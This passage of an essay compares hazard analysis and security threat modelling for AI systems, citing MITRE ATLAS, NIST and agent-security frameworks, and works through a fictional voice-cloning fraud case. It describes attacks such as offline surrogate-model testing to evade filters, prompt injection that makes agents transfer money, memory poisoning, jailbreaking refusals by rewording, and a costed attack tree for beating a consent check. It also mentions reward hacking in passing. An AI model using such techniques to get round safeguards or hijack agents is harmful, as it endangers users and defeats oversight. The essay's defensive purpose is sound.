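The arithmetic can be different, though. An analyst may assign a probability to each basic event in a fault tree, but in an attack tree she can instead assign each step the amount of money, time or skill it requires. These amounts add up at an "and" gate, while only the lowest counts at an "or" gate because the adversary can choose which branch to take.

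This changes the value of a safeguard. On the driverless train, a second pressure sensor makes an accident less likely even if the designers do nothing about the other causes. On the image-sharing site, if bribing a moderator costs less than fooling the model, making the model twice as hard to fool gains nothing against an adversary who knows both costs, because he would bribe the moderator anyway. Real adversaries don't always know the costs, and some are better at attacking models than at bribing people, so the improvement may still help. But this is why security engineers worry so much about the cheapest branch of the tree.

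Finally, other people try to break the system, and the analyst corrects the threat model when they succeed in a way she did not expect. These tests can reveal a false assumption about what an adversary can do, which more work on the diagram would not.

Shevchenko and colleagues found no comprehensive study comparing all twelve methods, so their ratings draw on a few smaller comparisons and case studies. They judge that STRIDE misses threats at a moderately high rate, and they do not expect consistent results when a team repeats the analysis. Attack trees are more consistent but require analysts with a lot of security expertise. Critics of STPA-Sec complain that analysts have to supply their own knowledge of attackers, and to some extent that is also true of these methods.

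### Catalogues of attacks on machine learning

One way to supply that knowledge is to record what attackers have already done. An early attempt for machine learning was *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft published in 2019 with researchers from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an active adversary subverts the system to reach a goal, such as causing a misclassification, learning private training data or stealing the model. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is formally correct but unsafe.

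The first group has eleven entries, including poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The second has six, including side effects and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Some entries in the two groups describe much the same weakness. A model may misclassify a picture because an attacker has altered it slightly, which is an intentional failure, or because the picture is tilted or noisy, which is an unintentional one. The two failures need different remedies, although supporters of the control view could argue that the model's fragility in both cases proves their point. Developers can train the model on tilted and noisy pictures, but an attacker will look for the alterations that they left out.

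The largest current catalogue is MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, bases it on attacks observed in the real world and realistic demonstrations by red teams. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of computer intrusions, which groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is something the adversary is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

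Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen of them, including initial access, credential theft and exfiltration, have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two without a counterpart are the best evidence that machine learning needs something new.

The first of these is AI Model Access, which ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place its data comes from. Someone who can put a sticker on a railway platform therefore has access to the obstacle detector, even without using a computer.

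The other is AI Attack Staging, in which the adversary prepares an attack for a particular model. He might read the image-sharing company's research papers to learn what kind of model it uses, then download a similar public model and train it to imitate the company's filter. He can test thousands of altered pictures on his imitation and upload only one that gets past it. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. The operators see none of his failed tests, so he can learn what works while staying hidden. Limiting the number of pictures each user may submit would not stop this testing, and MITRE notes that such offline techniques are hard to prevent for this reason.

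Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. In the 2026 version, acquiring public models, data and software to prepare an attack is "realized", while mining a target's journal articles is only "feasible". A team with little time can start with the "realized" techniques.

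Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. They describe a project with banks, software companies and security firms that helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns AI agents, which take actions on their own and often have more permissions than an ordinary user account. The project also produced scripts that let companies rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a chatbot instructions that its operator did not intend it to follow.

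Other catalogues are moving in the same direction. On November 9, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). It sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agents. MITRE added techniques involving AI to ATT&CK itself in October, according to its *Updates* (2026), so attacks on AI and ordinary computer intrusion may be less distinct than two separate catalogues suggest.

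### The objection that the list never ends

Young and Leveson argue that threats are too numerous to list and that teams who plan around an imagined enemy often prepare for the wrong one. The growth of ATLAS seems to support the first point. It had 30 techniques when MITRE (2021) launched it and 66 in September 2025. By August 2026 it had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?* by the security company Expel. Shevchenko and colleagues also note that STRIDE suffers from "threat explosion", in which the number of threats on an analyst's list grows rapidly.

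Anderson and Needham give some support to the second complaint. Surveys of banks and electricity meters showed that most security failures came from criminals exploiting blunders in design and management. Few came from the clever attacks on encryption that many people expected. Designers often protected the wrong things. An analyst who began with the loss, a meter supplying electricity that nobody had paid for, might well have noticed that the tariff code was unprotected.

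A security engineer can answer that a catalogue of techniques doesn't need a separate entry for each enemy. If an amateur and a foreign intelligence service both fool a filter with an altered picture, they are using the same technique, and a defence against it works against both. Engineers may also need fewer defences than the catalogue has entries, because one defence may deal with many techniques.

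Another answer is to assume a very capable attacker, so that it matters less who he is. A protocol that survives him should survive a weaker attacker too. Anderson and Needham assume that the attacker controls the whole network and can change any message. Pay-television companies had learned that this was realistic, though Anderson and Needham admit that it may seem extreme. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a signal telling the decoder to disable the customer's card. Hackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked that message.

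This is close to Young and Leveson's advice to remove the vulnerability and stop worrying about who might exploit it. It works well for Alice and Bob because they can share a key that Charlie doesn't have. It works less well for the image-sharing site, which has to accept pictures from strangers and can't give a secret key only to the honest ones. The approach also protects only what the analyst has modelled. A perfect protocol won't help if a clerk gives his password to anyone who calls, which is the sort of sloppy procedure Young and Leveson had in mind.

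A team facing an endless list of threats can rank them by their likely effect and decide when to stop for now. Shevchenko and colleagues recommend a method called PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) partly because its analysis of risk and impact keeps the number of threats manageable. They advise teams to set milestones, since nobody can refine a threat model forever, and to repeat some of the steps whenever the system changes. NIST (2026) goes further and supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems with a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI.

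Security engineers could add that the control view only moves the endless list of attacks to STPA's fourth step, where the number of deliberate causes grows as fast as the number of techniques in ATLAS. An analyst using Young and Leveson's method may still see sooner which causes don't matter, because she has already linked them to losses.

Security engineering also has general rules, which cover attacks that nobody has listed. Anderson and Needham's most important rule is that a message should state explicitly who it is for, what it is and when it was sent. A designer who followed this rule would have put Bob's name in the 1978 protocol and prevented Lowe's attack without having imagined such an attack. The rule would also have exposed a flaw in a 1982 protocol that let Bob impersonate Alice and went unnoticed for twelve years. Anderson and Needham don't claim that their rules are sufficient,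 and they expect somebody to devise a new kind of attack every so often. They also arrived at the rules by studying how people had broken earlier protocols.

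## The case for using both, and how industry and government combine them

Anderson and Needham's rules can help an engineer write a protocol that an attacker can't abuse, but they won't help her notice that an obstacle detector misses wheelchair users. Some specialists therefore want developers to pursue both security and safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for AI. It describes safety as keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders.

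They don't expect everyone to accept these definitions, since some researchers treat security as part of safety and others do the reverse. They want every plan for managing AI risk to name both aims, so that nobody omits one by accident. For example, academics might campaign for laws on "AI safety" and assume that the phrase includes security. Officials from a field that separates the two might then write a law that doesn't cover attackers.

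### How one aim crowds out the other

Qi and colleagues worry that a team trained in one tradition will neglect the other. Security specialists may reject a safeguard that is easy to add because a determined attacker can get past it, even if it would prevent many accidents. Safety specialists may be satisfied with a safeguard that works in ordinary use and never try to break it.

Chatbot refusals are an example. Developers collect requests that a chatbot should turn down and train it until it rarely complies with them. This works fairly well on people who ask by mistake or out of curiosity, but somebody who badly wants the answer will keep rewording the request until the chatbot answers. Qi and colleagues would test the refusals separately for ordinary users and for attackers, and they don't think a bad result with attackers makes the refusals worthless.

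They apply the same reasoning to watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a text or picture as machine-generated. A watermark can inform readers as long as nobody tries to remove it. But an attacker who knows enough about the system can reword a text to remove the mark without changing the meaning. A law that requires watermarks may therefore work for honest publishers but do little to stop fraudsters.

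Some critics think attacks on refusals hardly matter, because the bomb-making instructions a chatbot produces after such an attack are usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken refusal is a security failure however bad the advice is, and that practice on weak models will prepare developers for stronger ones. That is reasonable, provided the defences carry over from one generation of models to the next.

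Their best evidence comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to manage the risks of these devices, but this general duty evidently wasn't enough to make them think about hackers. In 2014 the FDA had to issue guidance to get them to consider cybersecurity explicitly, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that required them to do so.

The evidence from research funding is weaker. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded work on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work in a separate programme. This shows that funders divide safety from security, but not that the division does damage, since the two agencies together funded both.

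The nuclear example partly supports keeping the aims apart. Negotiators have long handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately. American officials often found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than security methods, which could have exposed weaknesses in American systems. If they had insisted on treating the two together, they might have shared less. They also had to specify which one they meant, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). The International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more, which they can do without merging.

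Qi and colleagues counted words in a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was in a discussion of AI security. A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss attacks under the name of safety, but the gap is very large.

American law may encourage this neglect. A company that installs no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If it follows best practice and a user still bypasses its safeguards, a court might decide that the user caused the harm. In 2024 the industry had no settled standard for how hard safeguards should be to break, so companies had a clear reason to install them but less reason to strengthen them.

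### Methods that put attackers and failures in one analysis

Engineers in other industries have been combining the two kinds of analysis for years. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, identifies 33 combined methods that researchers published from 2012 to 2017 and tried on a case, a third of them from 2017 alone. In some methods, a team does a single joint analysis. In others, safety and security specialists work in parallel and then reconcile their results.

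One of the simplest joint methods is FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis), which adds attacks to the FMEA table. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues introduced it in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. The analyst lists each part's possible failures and uses the six STRIDE categories as prompts to list the ways somebody could attack it. An attack needs a vulnerability, which takes the place of the cause of a failure, and an attacker, who takes the place of chance.

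The analyst then estimates how likely the attack is by adding four scores, each from 1 to 3, for a total between 4 and 12. Two scores cover the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The other two cover how easy the system is to reach and how standard its components are, which matters because attackers know more about common equipment.

Schmittner and colleagues try this on a factory stand for testing engines. A device measures the engine, workers configure the device from a local screen, and maintenance staff check its condition over a mobile phone network. An attacker who impersonates the device could do several kinds of damage.

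| What the attacker does | Severity | Score for an insider | Score for a hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false data about the device's condition | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Captures a maintenance login | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts a change of settings | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

The last attack is catastrophic because the stand tilts the engine to test its lubrication, and a device that runs the wrong measuring cycle while the engine is tilted could destroy both the engine and the stand. Analysts who considered only random faults in their FMEA might have rated this failure very unlikely.

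The scores are doubtful. In this example, the insider has little technical skill but still scores higher than the hacker for an attack that requires a fake mobile base station, because the method adds motivation and skill together and he is highly motivated. Schmittner and colleagues admit that they have little data on how often attacks happen. They cite an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put decoy industrial systems online and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. They also say that nobody has calibrated the scores against the probabilities of ordinary failures, so a team can't use them to decide whether to deal with a worn sensor or an intruder first.

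FMVEA also considers only one cause at a time, as FMEA does. It rates the stolen login as insignificant because the theft does no direct damage, although an attacker could use it as the first step towards something much worse. Even so, the basic idea remains popular in the car industry. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) combines failures and threats in a similar way for car chips, and adds numerical factors for the connections between them.

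CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from what people do with a system. The team first describes normal uses, such as a control-room operator reopening the doors of a driverless train. It then draws "misuse cases", such as an intruder logging in as the operator, and diagrams that show step by step how an attack or a failure would unfold. The team uses guide words such as "late" or "more" to think of further problems, and records the results in a single table. Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018), in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, tried the method with two suppliers of air-traffic software and concluded that it was easy to use but needed more detailed instructions.

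*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) builds on STPA instead, and is designed for systems such as power grids, in which computers control physical equipment. An ordinary control structure doesn't show which cables and computers carry the commands, so STPA-SafeSec adds a second diagram that does. The analyst can then trace an unsafe control action, such as closing the train's doors on a passenger, to a network link that an attacker could reach. This gives her some of the help in finding deliberate causes that critics said STPA-Sec lacked.

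### Safety arguments that must survive hostile acts

In industries such as railways and nuclear power, a company may have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) keep safety as the goal but require every claim in the argument to hold even when somebody is trying to make it fail.

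Their example is a device such as a medical infusion pump. The main claim is that the pump, once installed, delivers its service properly. Narrower claims support it: the staff know how to use the pump, somebody has configured it correctly, the hospital received the same model the evaluators tested, and the pump will keep working.

An attacker changes how likely each hazard is to cause harm, though not the hazards themselves, and makes nearly every claim harder to support. The claim about delivery must now rule out tampering on the way as well as careless substitutions by the supplier. The claim about the future has to cover attackers who become more capable, so the hospital may need to replace the pump before it wears out. Even the evidence is open to doubt, since somebody could alter a testing tool so that it hides the faults it finds.

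Some claims are entirely new, for instance that the pump does not leak information that would help an attacker and that nobody can use it to attack other equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a large part of the safety case has to deal with security explicitly. They also expect companies to have difficulty showing that they have reduced security risks as low as is reasonably practicable, which is a standard test in British safety law.

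Engineers at McMaster University in Canada arrived at a similar approach after first treating safety and security as equals. They had done so in an assurance case for sending software updates to cars, which helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for secure updates. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues explain that they came to doubt equal treatment because a malicious person can bypass the barriers designers put between a hazard and an accident. They therefore wanted to see whether they could use the safety argument itself to find where such a person would interfere.

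Bandur and colleagues chose a fast-food coffee cup as their example, partly to show that the problem isn't confined to software. Their safety case assumes that nobody has built toxic material into the cup. It also claims that the restaurant stores its cups away from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, and that someone checks the storage area every week. All of this relies on people doing the right thing, so the researchers mark each claim that a malicious person could make false.

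The simplest repair is to add security claims beside the safety claims: the restaurant locks the store, vets the people who can enter it and protects the packages from tampering. Bandur and colleagues dislike this because handling safety and security separately duplicates work and makes conflicts between them harder to notice. They instead rewrite the claims so that the packages sit in a restricted and monitored area where moisture, pressure and toxic substances can't harm the cups "by accident or malicious action". At least two people do the weekly check, and nobody can alter the record of it afterwards.

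The same exercise would help with machine learning. A safety case for the driverless train might assume that objects on the platform are there by chance. An analyst who noted that a malicious person could break this assumption would have good reason to consider stickers, even if she had never read a catalogue of attacks.

Bandur and colleagues use their example to reject the view that malicious behaviour is no different from a mistake. A good lid prevents a spill when someone knocks the cup over, but a malicious person could damage the lid without the customer noticing. Young and Leveson could still list "the lid is defective" as a hazard and include sabotage among its causes, so the example doesn't quite refute them. But the remedy depends on the cause, as it did with Stuxnet. A stronger lid would help against clumsiness, but protecting against sabotage calls for a seal that shows tampering.

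Their method finds only the attacks that threaten safety, and they say it isn't a full security analysis. For example, the safety case for a cup would not cover a thief copying the restaurant's customer database.

### When safety and security conflict

A fire door has to let people out quickly and keep intruders out. Designers can avoid most of the conflict with a door that opens freely from the inside and locks only from the outside. Electronic locks reintroduce the conflict because they must either open or stay shut when the power fails, and an intruder may cut the power or set off the fire alarm to get in. Legislators usually resolve it through building and fire codes that put escape first. The building's owner then has to stop intruders another way, such as with a guard.

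On a network, the conflict is often about time. Lisova and colleagues point out that encrypting a message delays it, possibly beyond the limit that safety requires. The system's designers have to resolve this conflict, which is fairly easy if they know the limit early. They may also find that the message doesn't need to be secret. A command to stop a train only has to be genuine, so a message authentication code like Alice's may be enough. If the two teams compare their designs only at the end, one of them may have to start again.

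Software updates cause a longer-lasting conflict. Schmittner and colleagues note that security measures have a much shorter life than safety measures and need more frequent updates. But evaluators approve the version they tested, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that showing a digital device is still equivalent after a "small" change can be hard. A quick update may therefore close a vulnerability but weaken the case for safety. In a regulated industry such as medical devices, the regulator decides which changes need a new approval, whereas a chatbot's developer usually makes that decision alone.

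With machine learning, safety and security can also conflict inside the model. Lin and colleagues point out that training on adversarial examples can reduce accuracy, and Qi and colleagues cite evidence that an obstacle detector trained this way may also cope less well with natural changes in the environment. Most railways would be worse off with a detector that ignores stickers but misses more passengers. The developer makes this choice during training, so the railway company needs to say beforehand which mistakes it can tolerate.

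Openness is harder to settle, because the same information helps investigators and attackers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) calls for tamper-resistant records of everything an AI agent does, so that people can find out what went wrong. It also lists logs as one place users' private data can leak from. The company that runs the agent can reduce this conflict by keeping full records but limiting who may read them. That works less well when the investigator is a journalist or a rival researcher, because the company has little reason to give them access.

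### What governments and AI developers do

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 as voluntary guidance, lists safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. For safety, NIST refers developers to fields such as transport and healthcare, and for security to its own Cybersecurity Framework. NIST still publishes its detailed advice on attacks separately, most recently in the November 2026 draft on adversarial machine learning. A company that follows all this guidance will cover both subjects, but it has to work out for itself how they affect each other.

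The European Union combines safety and security in one code of practice. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can show that it complies by signing the code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a written policy for managing those risks. The safety commitments in the code's Safety and Security chapter require safeguards that still work when users try to get round them, and separate security commitments require developers to protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access.

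The chapter therefore treats a user who talks a chatbot out of its refusals as a problem for safety measures, while Lin and colleagues would call the same user a security problem. The difference does little harm here, because the developer has to prepare for that user either way. Qi and colleagues hoped for roughly this when they asked people to name both aims and worry less about definitions.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to have such a policy, but they must publish it and can be fined up to a million dollars for violating it. Under the EU's code, developers give the policy to a regulator, who can ask questions about it. Publication lets any outsider compare a company's promises with its conduct. It may also help attackers a little, though most of the policies are too general to be of much use to them.

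Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also apply only to policy versions from 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments in revisions without a clear explanation.

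In these policies, the imbalance that Qi and colleagues found in the Llama report partly reverses. Developers concentrate on a few dangers chosen in advance, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and these mostly involve people who mean harm. Their plans for a model that escapes human control are much less developed and often amount to a list of research topics. Most developers also score close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. A hazard analysis such as STPA is meant to find such risks, so the companies could improve their policies considerably by borrowing from safety engineering.

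The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work now explicitly includes fraud by people who use AI as its makers intended, although such fraud fits the traditional idea of security badly. Bias, which harms people without any attacker, is no longer a priority. In June 2025 the American government also removed "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

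Companies that build AI agents have a practical reason to combine safety and security, because an agent can quickly turn a security failure into harm. Ghosh and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, define safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and treat security as one part of it. They link each security failure to the harm it may cause. For example, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get the agent to transfer its user's money, and one who corrupts the agent's memory may get it to make dangerous decisions based on events that never happened.

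They think the usual severity scores for software vulnerabilities are inadequate because a small weakness in one tool can lead to serious harm once the agent passes the tool's output to another. To find such chains, they run the agent in an isolated test environment with other AI models. One model plants false documents or malformed commands, and another follows what the agent does at each step. The developers then put defences where the attacks got through, and a third model operates those defences while the agent is in use.

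In practice, most of their testing is about security. They released records of 10,796 runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, and only 400 of these were without an attack. Yet some of their own examples of harm involve no attacker. For instance, an agent asked to plan an efficient day may cancel a doctor's appointment because it isn't work. Simulated attacks are unlikely to reveal that mistake.

### Which analysis should lead

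Qi and colleagues say that safety often depends on security and acknowledge that the two can conflict, but they don't say which analysis should come first or how to settle a conflict. An engineer could fairly object that "use both" is empty advice without that guidance.

The medical device example shows that the advice still has some use. Once manufacturers had to consider cybersecurity explicitly, they asked questions that the older rules had let them ignore, whichever analysis they did first. But the advice only covers which risks to consider, so two teams could follow it perfectly and still design a door that traps people in a fire or lets burglars in.

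Combined methods are usually built around safety. Bandur and colleagues recommend doing the safety analysis first and then searching it for places where an attacker could do damage. Bloomfield and colleagues start from an existing safety case, and Ghosh and colleagues make safety the overall aim. The main advantage, which Young and Leveson identified, is that a team which already knows which losses matter can ignore many attacks that don't lead to them.

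The disadvantage is that the team may never get as far as analysing security. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* describes this happening to researchers working on critical infrastructure. The first version of their method combined STPA with a mathematical model of the system, and they expected to find most security problems when they looked for the causes of unsafe commands. Instead, they concentrated on safety and missed problems with no direct effect on it, such as a leak of the information that a controller uses to make decisions. An attacker can use that information to plan an attack that injures people. The researchers responded by adding an explicit model of adversaries to the method.

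Their experience suggests that safety can lead as long as somebody has the separate job of thinking like an attacker, and that the order should depend on the system. On a driverless train, where the worst losses are deaths and injuries, it makes sense to begin with the hazards. On the image-sharing site, where private pictures are among the main things to protect, a team that began with physical safety would start in the wrong place. The team could begin with losses if it counted loss of privacy as one, but it would still need a data-flow diagram to look for theft.

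Choosing whether to analyse safety or security first doesn't settle the conflicts between them. Fire codes prioritise escape whether the architect drew the exits or the locks first. Where no such code exists, a company needs someone with the authority to decide, and AI developers are particularly weak here. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

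## One voice-cloning service analysed both ways

A voice-cloning service copies a person's voice from a short recording and can then read out any text in that voice. Companies use these copies to dub films and narrate videos. Fraudsters use them to phone people and pretend to be a relative in trouble. This fraud is a good case for comparing a hazard analysis with a security analysis because it involves several parties. The provider checks consent, the victim answers the phone, and a bank pays out the money.

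### Copied voices and consent checks

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked people whether they had received such calls, and Brookman (2025) presented some of their answers to the US Senate in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. A grandparent in New York heard a grandson's voice say that he had been in a car accident at college, needed $5,000 and didn't want his parents to know. A bank teller said it was a scam, but the grandparent was sure of the voice and didn't believe her. Someone who had spent more than sixty years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a call from a supposed nephew. A parent in Minnesota learned from a location app that the daughter who seemed to be crying on the phone was at home.

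Some of these cases reach the courts. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate a relative who supposedly needed bail.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of this. Victims claimed losses of more than $5 million from "distress" scams, the category that includes calls using a relative's cloned voice. That is less than one percent of the total, but the true figure could be higher or lower, because many victims never report a fraud and frightened victims can't always tell a cloned voice from a human impersonator.

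Providers differ in how they check that the owner of a voice has agreed to the copy. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* criticised four of the six companies it assessed for failing to take basic steps. Brookman explains that the researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or similar statement confirming that they had the right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder by asking for a specific spoken phrase. Four of the six companies required only a name or an email address to open an account.

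Some checks in 2026 are stricter. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares the uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a platform that requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones, who can have the voice removed at any time. But one provider may use both strict and weak checks. In *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, "professional" clones require a live reading and a match with the speaker, while "instant" clones only require the user to state that the speaker has agreed, which the developers admit is the only safeguard against misuse.

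Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had caught before the clone was made, and how many only afterwards. Outsiders would need these figures to judge how well the checks work. She sent similar letters to LOVO, Speechify and VEED. ElevenLabs gave Axios a general statement about its safeguards for *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), and the other three companies did not immediately reply.

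### An invented service

The following service and all its figures are fictional. To copy a voice, a customer uploads a recording and reads a random text aloud. Software compares the two voices and gives them a similarity score out of 100, which the customer can see. A score of 80 or more passes. If the score is lower, the software blocks the request for 24 hours. Anyone who asks the service to delete a copy of their voice must pass the same check to prove who they are.

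A fraudster wants to copy the voice of Daniel, a student, then phone Daniel's grandmother Rose and ask her for $8,000 in bail money.

### The hazard analysis

An analyst using STPA-Sec begins with two losses: a person loses money to a caller who uses a copied voice, and a person loses the trust of others, who believe he said things he never said. Both can result from one hazard, in which the service produces speech in the voice of somebody who doesn't consent to it. This hazard covers a schoolfriend's joke or a software error as well as fraud.

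The analyst then draws the control structure, which runs from the provider's managers to Rose's bank.

| Who gives commands | To what or whom | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Safety team and support team | Set targets and rules | Monthly figures on fraud and complaints |
| Safety team | Consent check and accounts | Sets the pass mark, blocks accounts | Scores, reports of abuse |
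| Support team | Accounts | Lifts blocks, approves exceptions | Customers' complaints |
| Consent check | Requests to make, use or delete a copy | Blocks a request or lets it through | The recording and the live reading |
| Rose | Her bank | Orders a payment | Confirmation from the bank |
| Bank | Rose's payments | Holds or releases a payment | Rose's answers to the teller's questions |

The fraudster appears in this table first as a customer whose requests the consent check handles and later as the source of the false information that reaches Rose, but never as someone who gives commands.

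The control structure already shows a conflict between the safety team and the support team. Both can change what an account is allowed to do, but their managers judge the safety team by how much fraud it prevents and the support team by how quickly it satisfies customers. The support team may therefore lift a block that the safety team had good reason to impose. Feedback to the safety team is also slow. The bank is usually the first organisation to hear about a fraud, but its reports take an average of twelve days to reach the team.

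Next, the analyst considers the command "block this request" and asks how it could lead to the hazard.

- Nobody gives the command when it is necessary. A stranger asks for a copy of Daniel's voice, and the consent check lets the request through.
- The consent check gives the command when it should not. Daniel discovers the copy and asks the service to delete it, but he has a cold, scores 71 and gets blocked. The copy stays in use.
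- The command comes too late. The safety team blocks the fraudster's requests twelve days after his call to Rose, and by then he has used the copy on other people.
- The command stops too soon. The block on a stranger's request ends after 24 hours, although he still has no consent, and he tries again.

The second item is easy to miss, since a block sounds safe. The analyst notices it because she has to ask how giving the command could be dangerous, as well as how leaving it out could be.

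For the fourth item, the analyst would also ask what happens when a block lasts too long. A long block on a deletion request keeps Daniel's copy in use, as in the second item. A long block on making or using a copy can't lead to this hazard, but it could leave an honest customer who has lost her speech without the voice she talks with. The analyst would have to add a second hazard to cover that problem.

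Blocks that end too soon are a problem for real providers. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how it prevents banned users from coming back. If an account requires only an email address, a banned user can open another one, so the block has to apply to more than the account.

The analyst now writes scenarios to explain why the consent check might let a stranger copy Daniel's voice. In one accidental scenario, a programmer installs a new version of the comparison software that gives everybody higher scores, and nobody raises the pass mark. A stranger who would have scored 65 now scores 82, and the check approves him even though it worked as designed. The remedy is to test every new version on pairs of recordings from different people before customers use it.

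In a case of deliberate harm, the check correctly rejects the stranger, but he pays a member of the support team to approve his request as an exception. Testing the software wouldn't help. The provider could instead require a second employee, from the safety team, to agree to every exception.

The analyst can also look for a remedy that works in both scenarios. For example, before releasing a copy, the service could compare the voices again with an independent program whose result nobody in the support team can override. This second comparison would catch the faulty update as well as the bribe.

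Further along the control structure, Rose orders a payment because she believes Daniel is in jail. The teller suspects a scam and tries to stop her. In STPA's terms, the teller's warning is a safe command that may have no effect, as happened with the grandparent in New York. Rose needs information that doesn't depend on the voice. The bank could hold the payment until she has called Daniel on a number she already has. Families can also agree on a safe word in advance, as a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommends in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026).

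Asking Rose to prove her identity to the bank by voice would not help, because she really is the person who wants the payment. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) lists attacks on banks' voice authentication as a separate route to harm, in which the copied voice deceives the bank itself.

### The security analysis

A security analyst looking at the same service first identifies what she wants to protect, Daniel's voice and Rose's savings, and who might want to misuse the voice to get the savings. She considers two adversaries. One is an opportunist who knows Daniel's family and can spend $400. The other is a gang that plans to call 100 families and can spend $50,000, or $500 per family.

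She then draws a small attack tree and estimates what each step would cost the opportunist.

- Get money from Rose with a copy of Daniel's voice (the adversary needs all three steps)
  - Find a recording of Daniel and some facts about his family: $20
  - Obtain speech in Daniel's voice (any one of these will do)
    - Keep trying the consent check until it lets a request through: $60
    - Use a rival service that has a weaker check but makes poorer copies: $150
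    - Pay an employee to approve the request: $2,000
  - Make the call and collect the money: $250

With the cheapest option for the middle step, the opportunist's total in dollars is

20 + min(60, 150, 2,000) + 250 = 330.

A fraudster can afford the $60 it costs to keep trying the consent check. The analyst asks why it costs so little, and sees that the service shows every customer their score, so a fraudster can tell whether he is getting closer to the pass mark. She estimates that hiding the score and the pass mark and limiting the number of attempts will raise the cost to $600.

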